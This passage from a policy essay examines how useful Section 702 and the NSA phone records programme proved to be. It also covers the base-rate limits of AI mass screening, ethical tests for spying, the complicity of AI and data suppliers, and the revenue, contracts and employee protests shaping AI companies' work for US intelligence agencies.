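These objections seriously weaken the study as a test of Section 702, whose purpose is to collect intelligence on foreigners. They are much less effective as a defence of the phone records programme, because its purpose was to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States. Bergen and colleagues also doubted that the government would hide major successes while it was fighting to save the programmes. The board could see the classified evidence that Wittes thought the study lacked, and it reached much the same conclusion about phone records.

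### Section 702 has a better record

Geoffrey Stone, a law professor who served on Obama's review panel, said Section 702 had produced better results than the phone records, and called the difference "night and day". The PCLOB also found real value in Section 702 in 2014, and in 2023 it judged the country safer with the programme. The board's staff agreed in a third review in April 2026.

The staff reported that 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. CIA director John Ratcliffe had testified that such information was responsible for 70 percent of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90 percent of its successful interceptions of synthetic drugs. The staff also reported that Section 702 information helped foreign police arrest people planning an attack on a concert in Europe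 and let the FBI warn a former senior American official whom Iranian hackers had been researching.

Percentages like these mostly measure how much the agencies use a source, not how much they need it. A newspaper might quote one press agency in most of its articles and still be able to get the same facts from another. Investigators didn't need the mass collection of phone records, because they could request a suspect's records from the phone company.

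Section 702 is harder to replace. Once the remaining court authorisations expire, the government will generally have to return to FISA's original procedure and get a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies estimated they had 349,823 targets in 2025. It is hard to imagine the FISA court reviewing even a tenth of them individually, and many would not meet the probable-cause standard anyway. So heavy use is fairly good evidence of usefulness here, though it can't show how many of the targets were worth watching.

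The value of searching the collected messages for particular Americans is much less certain. The board's 2014 review was unanimous, but its members split 3–2 along party lines in 2023, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. The majority wanted a court to approve the search terms before agencies could see the results, as Marquis explained in *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (2023). The board found that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations, according to a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, which advocates tighter limits.

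The same board saw more value in searches that protect Americans, such as checking whether foreign hackers have broken into a company's email. The PCLOB staff also described a 2023 counterterrorism case in which the FBI identified someone in the United States who had been researching critical infrastructure sites, searched the Section 702 data for that person, and disrupted a possibly imminent attack less than a month later.

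The FBI has since cut its searches for Americans from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff thought new legal safeguards were deterring unnecessary searches, but they also worried that agents were avoiding useful ones because of paperwork and fear of punishment. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be breaking the search rules on a wide scale. That finding is about compliance and doesn't show whether the searches produced useful information.

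### Why rare targets are hard to find

The phone records programme predates the AI that Amodei worries about. An AI system that combined phone records with other personal data might well find connections that the NSA's analysts missed. But an agency that used such a system to search a whole population for suspects would face a problem that better data alone may not solve.

Suppose that 300 million people include 3,000 targets, and that an AI system correctly flags 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These invented figures describe a very accurate system. An agency could run the system on the whole population or only on 10,000 people it already had reason to suspect, of whom 100 are targets.

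| | Whole population | Existing suspects |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 300 million | 10,000 |
| Real targets | 3,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 2,970 | 99 |
| Others flagged | about 3 million | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a target | about 0.1% | 50% |

The system is equally accurate in both columns, but the base rate, the share of people in the group who are targets, differs. If that share is *p*, and the system catches a share *s* of the targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the chance that a flagged person is a target is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than real finds. Checking everyone flagged in the first column would take 12,000 agents about a year if each check took one agent a working day. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

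A defender of mass screening could argue that nobody would act on a single flag. As long as the tests' errors are unrelated, a second test with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 30,000, and a third would cut them to about 300, while losing few real targets. But an aid worker who often phones Yemen, sends money there and flies to the region may be flagged by all three tests for the same innocent reason.

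The NSA's analysts started from a suspicious number rather than screening everyone's phone records in this way. But each round of contacts brought in people they had less reason to suspect. If each phone had 100 contacts, three rounds would reach up to a million numbers, nearly all belonging to people with no link to terrorism. The board recommended dropping the third round, and Brand, who wanted to keep the programme, thought this could be done without losing operational value.

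The usefulness of a technology therefore depends on how it is used. Tracing a suspect's phone contacts is an old and valuable technique, but collecting nearly everyone's records to do it added very little. An AI model might likewise be very good at translating a courier's emails and almost useless for picking terrorists out of a national database. A company told that its product is "useful for intelligence" still doesn't know which kind of use it is supporting.

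False alarms matter less if the government wants to watch a large group. A ruling party may have millions of critics, so an AI system that lists them does not need to pick out a handful of people among millions. The problem of false alarms is a good argument against mass screening for terrorists, but it would do little to hinder political surveillance.

### Who can check the claims

An outsider can read that Section 702 helped stop an attack on a concert but can't find out what the police already knew. The agencies themselves supplied the PCLOB staff with most of the public examples, though the staff saw more than they could publish and gave a fuller classified version to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

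Companies that supply data or technology for surveillance often don't know how useful it was. An email provider may never learn what investigators found in the messages it handed over. An AI company might know how often analysts use its model, and a satisfied customer might renew the contract, but the company can't tell from either whether an investigation would have ended differently without its product. Engineers with security clearances may learn more, but they can't share it freely with colleagues or the public.

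The agencies respond that publicising a success can reveal how they achieved it and help the next target escape. Judge William Pauley accepted this in December 2013 when he upheld the phone records programme, writing that giving examples was "a dangerous stratagem for the Government". Eleven days earlier, another federal judge, Richard Leon, had ruled against the programme, finding an "utter lack of evidence" that searching the database had ever prevented an attack by being faster than other methods. The agencies add that people with clearances, including judges, congressional committees and the PCLOB, can check their claims in secret.

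Secret oversight can work, as when the board used classified evidence to reject the government's main success stories about the phone records programme. But the FISA court had kept approving that programme for seven years, and for over four of those years the board had no members. The government had cited the Mihdhar case in its applications to the court. Only the government's lawyers appeared before the judges, so nobody argued that an ordinary request for the safe house's calls would have been enough.

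The board has been weak again since 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, dismissed the 2026 review as "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules adopted by the full board in 2024, and a board with a quorum had also approved the project that December. The review's broad conclusion is believable because earlier, bipartisan boards reached it too. Its newer examples deserve more caution because no comparably independent group has vouched for them.

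Public claims have not become easier to test. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes President Trump crediting Section 702 with helping to bring military success in Venezuela and Iran.

Cook thought the board was too harsh on the phone records programme, but in 2014 she too suggested that the agencies develop ways to measure each programme's value against that of other tools, and repeat the assessment regularly. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked for something similar shortly before Section 702 lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service, they urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify which targets they might lose intelligence on without the law, and how else they could collect it.

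## Does usefulness make it right for a company to help?

A surveillance programme can be wrong even if an agency could prove that it works and that nothing else would have produced the same results. Opening every letter in the country would presumably catch some criminals, but few people would accept it. A company that helps also has to work out how much of the programme it is responsible for, since it usually neither picks the targets nor reads the results.

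### Tests for justified spying

Spies read private messages, deceive people and steal secrets, which would be wrong in ordinary life. Several writers have therefore adapted just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when a state may fight and whom it may attack. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out one version with the political scientist Mark Phythian. CREST Research's *Intelligence ethics not an oxymoron* sets out seven tests:

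- **Just cause:** the operation serves a purpose that the law allows, such as national security or the prevention of serious crime.
- **Right intention:** officials have no hidden political motive.
- **Proportionality:** the ethical risks are in line with the harm that the operation is meant to prevent.
- **Right authority:** someone senior enough approves the operation, and independent overseers can hold that person to account.
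- **Reasonable prospect of success:** officials have sound reasons to expect results from this particular operation.
- **Discrimination:** the agency can limit its intrusion on people who are not its targets.
- **Necessity:** no other reasonable method would achieve the aim at less ethical risk.

A programme's usefulness counts directly towards its prospect of success and provides the benefits that officials weigh when judging proportionality. A very useful programme could still fail most of the other tests.

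In a hypothetical case, a country's intelligence service uses one AI system in two ways to try to stop a foreign spy agency from sabotaging the country's power grid. First, the AI translates the foreign agency's internal messages, which the service has intercepted, and picks out those about power stations. Second, the service buys location, browsing and financial records on all 800,000 residents of one of its own cities, and the AI builds a profile of each resident to look for anyone who might be helping the saboteurs. Both uses produce a lead that helps to stop the attack.

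The cause is the same in both cases, and it is a good one. But Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, argues that officials must justify each operation by the threat its targets pose, and must keep justifying it as it continues. He thinks the NSA's mass collection programmes lacked a just cause because they were not a response to a clear, direct threat. The power grid plot is a clear threat, but nearly all of the city's residents have nothing to do with it.

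The two uses differ more sharply on **necessity**. Spies hide their plans, so the service probably has no gentler way to learn what the foreign agency intends. In the city, it could start with the intercepted messages and investigate the contacts named in them. Profiling everyone skips the milder steps of what Bellaby calls a "ladder of escalation", on which an agency begins with mild methods and moves to more harmful ones only as the evidence grows.

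The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that the rules of war transfer this well. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021), he objects that war should be a last resort, while intelligence should come first. He is right about the order, but a government still has to choose between ways of spying, and some harm far fewer people than others.

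Proportionality is a separate matter, as Macnish (2014) explains in *Just Surveillance*. An intrusion can be the only way to achieve an aim and still be excessive. Bugging every phone in a city might be the only way to catch a particular gang of car thieves, but catching them would not justify that much intrusion. *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* concludes instead that a theory of justified surveillance needs only a necessity condition, with proportionality as a rough guide in practice. That could work if "do nothing" counts as one of the alternatives, but officials would then have to weigh the good a programme does against the harm of running it at all, which is a judgement of proportionality.

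In weighing an operation, Bellaby counts all its harms but only the benefits that serve its just cause, much as a boost to the economy cannot justify a war. Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, also argues that only certain benefits and harms count. So if the city's profiles happened to expose some tax cheats, that would not help to justify the profiling, and neither would the supplier's revenue or the experience its engineers gained.

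The harm to weigh against this is that 800,000 people lose some privacy. Bellaby would add wider harms, such as damage to the trust that holds a community together, especially if the system singles out minorities. A defender of the programme might reply that no human ever reads most of the profiles. People disagree about whether an unread profile does any harm, but it does create a risk, because the service can search it later for some other reason. Still, a blackout could kill thousands of people, so profiling the city might pass this test if the threat were grave and certain enough.

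Profiling the city would be much harder to justify under the test of **discrimination**. Bellaby holds that people become legitimate targets through something about them, such as a job in a state's security apparatus or the possession of important information. The foreign agency's officers clearly qualify, but living in a city does not make its residents targets. Macnish considers the difficulty that agencies often watch people to find out whether they are guilty. He answers that officials should judge by the evidence they have beforehand. Officials who had good evidence did nothing wrong if the person turns out to be innocent, while those who had none did wrong even if the person turns out to be guilty. On this view, the lead that helped to stop the attack does not afterwards justify profiling the city.

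Searching the foreign agency's messages would also intrude on people's privacy. The messages will include notes to spouses and perhaps emails from the country's own citizens, so the service needs rules for discarding them. How an agency searches matters more here than which model it uses, so a narrower search of the purchased data might be acceptable. Omand allows agencies to hold data in bulk if they search it with precise criteria. If the AI looked only for residents who had met a known saboteur, the service would have a reason to examine each person it found.

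American practice does poorly on **authority** in both cases, because judges approve neither foreign collection under Executive Order 12333 nor the purchase of data. Bellaby also has little faith in the existing overseers. He argues that administrations have covered up wrongdoing, that judges defer to them, and that secrecy prevents other judges from reviewing the FISA court's reasoning. He proposes a panel of independent experts, confirmed in public by legislators, that could examine operations as they happen and publish its findings. Letting the panel publish secrets on its own judgement would alarm intelligence agencies, and Bellaby says little about what would happen if it made a mistake.

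Critics fear that borrowing from the ethics of war makes spying too easy to justify, because war suggests an emergency, while agencies mostly work in peacetime and sometimes spy on their own populations. The city example suggests that the tests can be strict, at least when people apply them one at a time. Searching the saboteurs' messages and profiling the city both helped to stop the same attack, but the search can pass all seven tests if the filters and oversight are good, while the profiling fails on necessity and discrimination.

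### When a supplier shares the blame

An AI company might supply both uses under one contract. Macnish suggests that a state can sometimes delegate its surveillance authority to a private firm. But a state cannot delegate authority it lacks, so an agency's request does not by itself make it right for the company to help.

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. If searching the saboteurs' messages is justified, there is no wrong for the company to be complicit in. That justification does not extend to profiling the city, and philosophers disagree about what would make the company responsible for it.

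Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on taking part. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft took part that no single crew member made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally joined in what the group did. His general principle is that people answer for the wrongs they commit together, "independently of the actual difference" each one makes. This does not mean everyone deserves equal blame. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives examples of what the Dresden crews might owe, including regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with post-war Germany.

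Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to a technology company. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, recounts them:

- An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in landmines. He dislikes this, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company.
- Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably go into weapons. The Defense Department pays for the work. She insists that she "only works in the lab", but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

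Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology when he says Miriam could not sincerely keep believing her own excuse, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether the person's description of the job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution it serves.

Kutz and Pauer-Studer write about individuals, but the same question applies to a company. A firm can fairly say "we only provide software" if it sells an agency the same licence it sells to everyone, but not if its engineers work with the agency's analysts to adjust a model until it profiles residents more accurately. Kutz's principle is less helpful with the ordinary licence. The seller has contributed something, but so has the agency's electricity supplier, and it seems odd to say that either has joined in the surveillance.

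Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin deal with this better because they treat complicity as a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book by the technology scholar Joseph Reagle, distinguishes contributors, who help with someone else's wrong, from co-principals, who carry it out together. A researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm contributes to later misuse but may not deserve any blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

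For contributors, the summary gives a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*B* is how bad the main wrong is. *R* is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely it acted, whether it knew it was contributing and whether it knew the project was wrong. *C* is the size of the contribution. This covers how essential it was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of events, whether the contributor could reverse it and whether the contributor helped with the planning. *S* is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

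The table applies the formula to the profiling of the city, with *B* set at 0.8. All the numbers are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Contributor | *R* | *C* | *S* | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company that should have asked about the use but did not | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AI company that learns of the profiling and renews its contract | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.22 |
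| AI company that also wants the profiling to succeed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Data broker that knows why the service wants the records | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.58 |

The broker does not share the purpose at all, but it gets the highest score because the profiles could not exist without its records. A company that acts only under a court order would have an *R* close to zero, so its blame would also be close to zero however much data it hands over. The AI company's product is the same in the first two rows, but its score is more than four times higher in the second because the company now knows what the service is doing.

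A company can't escape responsibility by avoiding finding out how its technology is used, because culpable ignorance counts much as knowledge does. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument by applying Lepora and Goodin's account to fertility clinics that sell unproven treatments. A company may not be to blame for being unable to see what analysts do on a classified network. But if it knows that agencies buy data in bulk, and signs an "all lawful uses" clause without asking about such data, it has chosen some of its ignorance.

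How essential a company's contribution is depends partly on whether another supplier would have stepped in. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if only some of the ways the wrong could have happened required it. Kutz would hold a participant accountable either way.

Lepora and Goodin (2013) accept in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to a wrong might be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. This gives some support to companies that hope to do good from the inside, but the condition is demanding, and the contribution remains wrong in itself. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that a complicit person at least owes a serious response, such as challenging the practice, reducing their own part in it, or openly admitting and justifying what they did. An intelligence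 contractor may be able to object in private, but secrecy rules can prevent it from explaining itself to the people whose data it helped to analyse.

### What the United Nations expects

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe what any business should do about human rights, including privacy, so a company can act without first settling these philosophical arguments. The UN's human rights chief presented them as an attempt at the first global standard of this kind, though they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

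The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm: causing it through its own activities, contributing to it, or being directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help put things right. A company with only a direct link should still try to prevent or reduce the harm.

In the city example, the intelligence service causes the harm. The broker contributes to it, and so does any firm that builds the profiling system. A company whose general AI model the service uses may have only a direct link to the harm. Philosophers might find that company blameless, but under the principles it should still act, for example by pressing the service to change how it uses the model. This is an advantage of the UN's approach, which focuses more on what a company should do next than on blame for the past.

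Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* says companies should identify possible harms, act on what they find, track whether the action works, and tell the people concerned how they are dealing with the problem. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from B-Tech, the UN human rights office's technology project, says companies should also use their influence on business partners.

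Intelligence work makes this process difficult. A company can assess the risks before it signs, but it can hardly track harm on a network it cannot see, or report on it to people who don't know anyone is watching them. Its best opportunity to act is therefore before the sale, while it can still ask questions and walk away.

### May a company refuse an elected government?

Altman raised a democratic objection to companies refusing to help with lawful programmes they conclude are wrong. The objection is that elected governments should decide.

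Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should settle questions such as whether AI should pick bombing targets, rather than leaving them to depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He has some sympathy for Anthropic, which he thinks resisted its government more forcefully than any other major AI company has.

Abiri also doubts that a company's values are a good stand-in for the public's. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude, in which it tells the model to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the company confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. In 2023 Anthropic had helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans, chosen to represent the population, proposed principles for an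 AI model. Their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Abiri writes that publishing principles makes a company more transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority.

The objection is easy to underestimate when one agrees with the refusal. Executives who can turn down a surveillance programme can also turn down a tax agency or an office that enforces civil rights law. If the few companies that make the best AI models all refused the same work, they would in effect impose a rule that no legislature had passed.

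On the other side, Congress can already require companies to help by passing a law that gives judges a role, as it did with Section 702. Where it has not done so, it has left companies free to decline, and an agency's request is closer to a customer's order than to a command from the voters.

Surveillance is also unusual because it can damage the elections that give a government its authority. It would be strange if respect for democracy required a company to help cause that damage. Under the UN's principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights beyond obeying national law, which also supports refusal.

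Abiri is right that a chief executive's conscience is a poor substitute for legislation, so it matters how a company refuses. If a company states its limits before it signs, the agency can look for another supplier and Congress can change the law. Switching off a product during an operation it dislikes would give the company something much closer to a veto over the government. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

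### Do foreigners have a weaker claim?

Anthropic and OpenAI rule out mass surveillance of Americans but accept foreign intelligence work. One of at least three reasons for this distinction is that a government has more power over its own residents than over people abroad.

Secret interception is more often the only method available abroad than at home. At home, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, search a suspect's house or question the neighbours. It usually can't do any of this abroad, and it can't ask the police of a hostile state to investigate that state's own spies. Surveillance at home also does political damage, on top of the personal harm, because it can frighten voters, journalists and opposition parties. Amodei's appeal to democratic values fits this political harm better than it fits a general concern for privacy.

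A state may also owe its residents more than it owes strangers, since it taxes them and makes the laws they live under, but this argument does not extend to companies. A company with customers in dozens of countries has made much the same promises to all of them, and under the UN's principles it should respect the rights of foreigners as well as compatriots.

Being foreign does not always make a person safer from the government that is watching. An army can kill someone it identifies from intercepted messages. An agency can pass what it learns to the person's own government, and one of the ethical problems Omand lists is sharing intelligence with countries that have different moral attitudes to interrogation and targeted killing. Allies could also watch each other's residents and exchange the results, which would expose both populations even if each government kept its promise not to spy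 at home.

The tests for justified spying depend mostly on what people do, so nationality matters less than it first seems. If the intelligence service has good evidence that a resident of its own city is working for the saboteurs, it may investigate that resident with a warrant, and the same AI system could properly help. If the service buys the records of 800,000 people in a foreign city and profiles them all, Bellaby would have the same reasons to object, because they have done no more to deserve it than the people at home. The political damage to the service's own country would be smaller, however.

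Nationality can therefore justify stricter rules at home, but it can't justify having almost none abroad. A company that promises only to support "lawful" foreign intelligence has roughly that policy, because American law protects foreigners so little. A company could go further and refuse to help profile any civilian population in bulk. The hardest case for this rule would be a war in which an army might need to watch a whole city to find the crews firing missiles from it. An exception could be reasonable, but the company would have to justify it by the threat and the lack of alternatives, not by the residents' nationality.

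## How strongly do revenue and staff influence the decision?

Most of the companies in this dispute receive surprisingly small direct payments for helping intelligence agencies, with Palantir the main exception. Even so, when a company says that it helps because the work is useful, critics often suspect that the real reason is money.

### What the contracts are worth

The AI contracts that the Pentagon's AI office announced in July 2025 each have "a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the government may spend under the agreement, but the government does not promise to spend that much. The amount it commits is called an obligation, and it can be a tiny fraction of the ceiling. Journalists often describe these agreements less precisely, as "$200 million contracts".

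The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), for example, valued OpenAI's agreement at $200 million but committed only $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at the start. The procurement database HigherGov still listed about $2 million in March 2026. Anthropic's agreement began with the same sum, and a separate OpenAI agreement with US Cyber Command was worth $3.5 million. The true totals could be higher, because a public database may miss classified work. Biddle found that the Pentagon had added items to the 2025 contracts, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

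The same gap exists across the government. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal AI contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026. The Pentagon accounted for nearly all of the contracts' value. They report that the contracts could eventually pay $91.8 billion, of which the government had committed $7.2 billion, or about 8 percent. That share should rise because many of the contracts have years to run.

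Large cloud contracts have ceilings too. Microsoft won a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion, which Amazon also wanted, but the Pentagon guaranteed only $1 million and cancelled the contract in 2021. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share its replacement, which has a ceiling of $9 billion until 2028.

These sums look even smaller next to the companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion when it won its contract, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). Anthropic's was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The table generously assumes that the Pentagon paid each AI company its full contract ceiling within a year and that Amazon won every order under the shared cloud contract.

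| Company | Government money per year | Company revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $200 million at most | $10 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | $200 million at most | $4 billion | 5% |
| Amazon's cloud business, 2025 | $1.6 billion at most | $129 billion | 1.3% |
| Palantir, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $4.6 billion | $9.3 billion | 50% |

The first two percentages are already out of date because the AI companies have grown so fast since then. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that rate it takes in $200 million in about 26 hours and $2 million in about 15 minutes.

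Palantir, by contrast, made $1.168 billion of its $2.313 billion in sales from commercial customers in the same quarter, which leaves about $1.145 billion from governments, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Its revenue from American businesses had just overtaken its revenue from the US government for the first time, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. Palantir could survive without any one surveillance contract, but giving up all government work would cost it about half its revenue.

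None of these figures shows surveillance revenue separately. Palantir's government sales include a lot of other work, and Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon didn't say which missions the 2025 AI contracts would support. Outsiders can't calculate what a company earns from surveillance, but it must be less than these totals.

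### What else a contract brings

AI companies do not seem to have been seeking quick revenue from the US government, since they offered it their products at a loss, which companies usually do because they expect something later. In August 2025 the GSA, the agency that buys for the rest of the government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* reports that the price was per agency and lasted a year, and that OpenAI had already made a similar offer to the executive branch.

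Companies can expect a larger contract to follow. The 2025 agreements were for prototypes, and US law lets an agency follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, if it held one for the prototype. A company that earns $2 million from a prototype may therefore be well placed to earn much more. When Anthropic won its award, it wrote that it looked forward to "deepening our collaboration across the Department".

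A company that has done some government work also finds the next job easier to win, because the work requires staff with security clearances and systems approved for secret data, and both take time and money to get. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Google's cloud had passed the Pentagon's security review for its most sensitive customers a month before the awards. On the day of the awards, xAI launched Grok for Government, a product line that any federal agency could buy.

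The companies also gained information and influence. Biddle found that all four contracts allowed the Pentagon to brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. It could also share the datasets it uses to test AI systems. A supplier with that information can design its next model around what the Pentagon will want to buy. In return, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models, and Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The objection is fair, because a supplier that helps write its customer's safety standards is unlikely to recommend one its own product would fail.

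In Anthropic's later lawsuit over the government's decision to exclude it, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that more than $150 million in annual revenue depended on existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Anthropic's total revenue was then running at more than $9 billion a year, so the Pentagon's share was under 2 percent. The company had a reason to estimate high because it was trying to prove that it had been harmed. But Ramasamy also said that the rate of revenue from public sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. That growth might make an executive care about the Pentagon far more than the current income would suggest.

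### How governments lower the price of cooperation

Governments can also make cooperation cheaper for a company, by covering its costs or protecting it from lawsuits. The US government has done both.

In August 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, citing documents that Snowden had leaked, that the NSA expected to spend $278 million that year on access to the networks of US telecommunications companies, down from $394 million in 2011. AT&T and Verizon had combined revenue of about $250 billion in 2013, so even if they had received all of the $278 million, it would have made up only about a tenth of one percent of their revenue.

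The *Guardian* reported the same month that the NSA had paid internet companies millions of dollars for costs connected with PRISM. The costs arose after Judge Bates ruled against the NSA's handling of upstream collection in 2011. The government then had to keep extending its court certifications, and the companies had to make changes each time. Yahoo replied that federal law requires the government to reimburse companies for obeying legal orders. Section 702 does require the government to pay providers "at the prevailing rate".

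Reimbursing a company for work it had no right to refuse seems fair, and may even protect privacy a little. Christopher Soghoian, then chief technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union's privacy project, told AP in 2013 that charging for surveillance discourages careless requests and leaves a paper trail. He also warned against letting it become a source of profit. A more troubling arrangement was reported by the *New York Times* that November. The CIA was paying AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its call records for the contacts of foreign terrorism suspects, under a voluntary contract and without a court order. The sum was tiny for AT&T, so it probably served more to cover the company's costs than to persuade it to help.

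Protection from lawsuits was worth far more. After the press exposed Bush's warrantless wiretapping in 2005, customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the telephone companies that had allegedly helped. Federal wiretap law allows damages of $10,000 or more for each person whose communications a company unlawfully intercepts or discloses. A case covering a million customers could therefore have led to a claim for $10 billion.

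Congress ended that risk in July 2008, in the same law that created Section 702. Judges had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified, with enough evidence, that:

- the President had authorised the programme between September 2001 and January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks;
- the government had told the company in writing that the programme was authorised and lawful.

The Attorney General could also have a case dismissed by certifying that the company had not helped, and the certificate could stay secret. A federal judge dismissed the main group of cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

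The Senate Intelligence Committee had supported immunity because the companies acted in good faith during an emergency, relying on written assurances from the government. It also feared that companies facing ruinous lawsuits would hesitate to help in the next emergency. The first point has some force, since a telephone company could not see the secret legal opinions behind the programme. But the committee also found that one of the government's letters cited the President's own lawyer as its authority that the programme was legal, while all the others cited the Attorney General, and a careful company might have asked why.

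The second point is harder to accept, because Congress had made companies liable for unlawful interception partly so that they would hesitate and check before helping. By forgiving them afterwards, Congress gave the next company that receives an urgent request and a reassuring letter less reason to check. Section 702 also protects providers from lawsuits when they obey a directive, but this is easier to defend because a provider can contest a directive in court before complying.

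### Why Google gave up Project Maven

A company with a small government contract may lose more money if engineers leave in protest than it earns from the work, particularly in AI, where a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. If that is roughly right, replacing two such people could cost as much as the $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

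The best-known case is Google's work on Project Maven. Its software labelled objects in drone footage, such as cars and people. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that this could help human operators choose targets for drone strikes. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published in April 2018. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war, and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Google's leaders defended the work at first, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Other contractors continued the project.

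Google had given up more than the size of the contract suggested. According to emails that The Intercept obtained that year, managers expected the work to bring in about $15 million at first and to grow to as much as $250 million a year. So the protest changed Google's decision even though substantial revenue was at stake. The employees did not get everything they wanted, because Google kept working with the military in other ways.

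The influence that Google's staff had over Maven in 2018 was unusual even then, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether staff power has since declined. In February 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to drop a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets for combat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

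### The protests of 2026

Employees tried again to influence their companies when the Pentagon demanded its "all lawful uses" clause. In late February 2026, workers at Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter asking their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon anyway.

In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a joint court brief. They warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). Senior staff rarely help a rival in court. But the brief opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, and someone could support it while being happy for their own employer to sell to the Pentagon.

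Nolan reported that some OpenAI staff objected to the company's deal and at least one senior employee resigned. Their objections, along with the customer boycott, may have contributed to the stricter wording on surveillance that followed.

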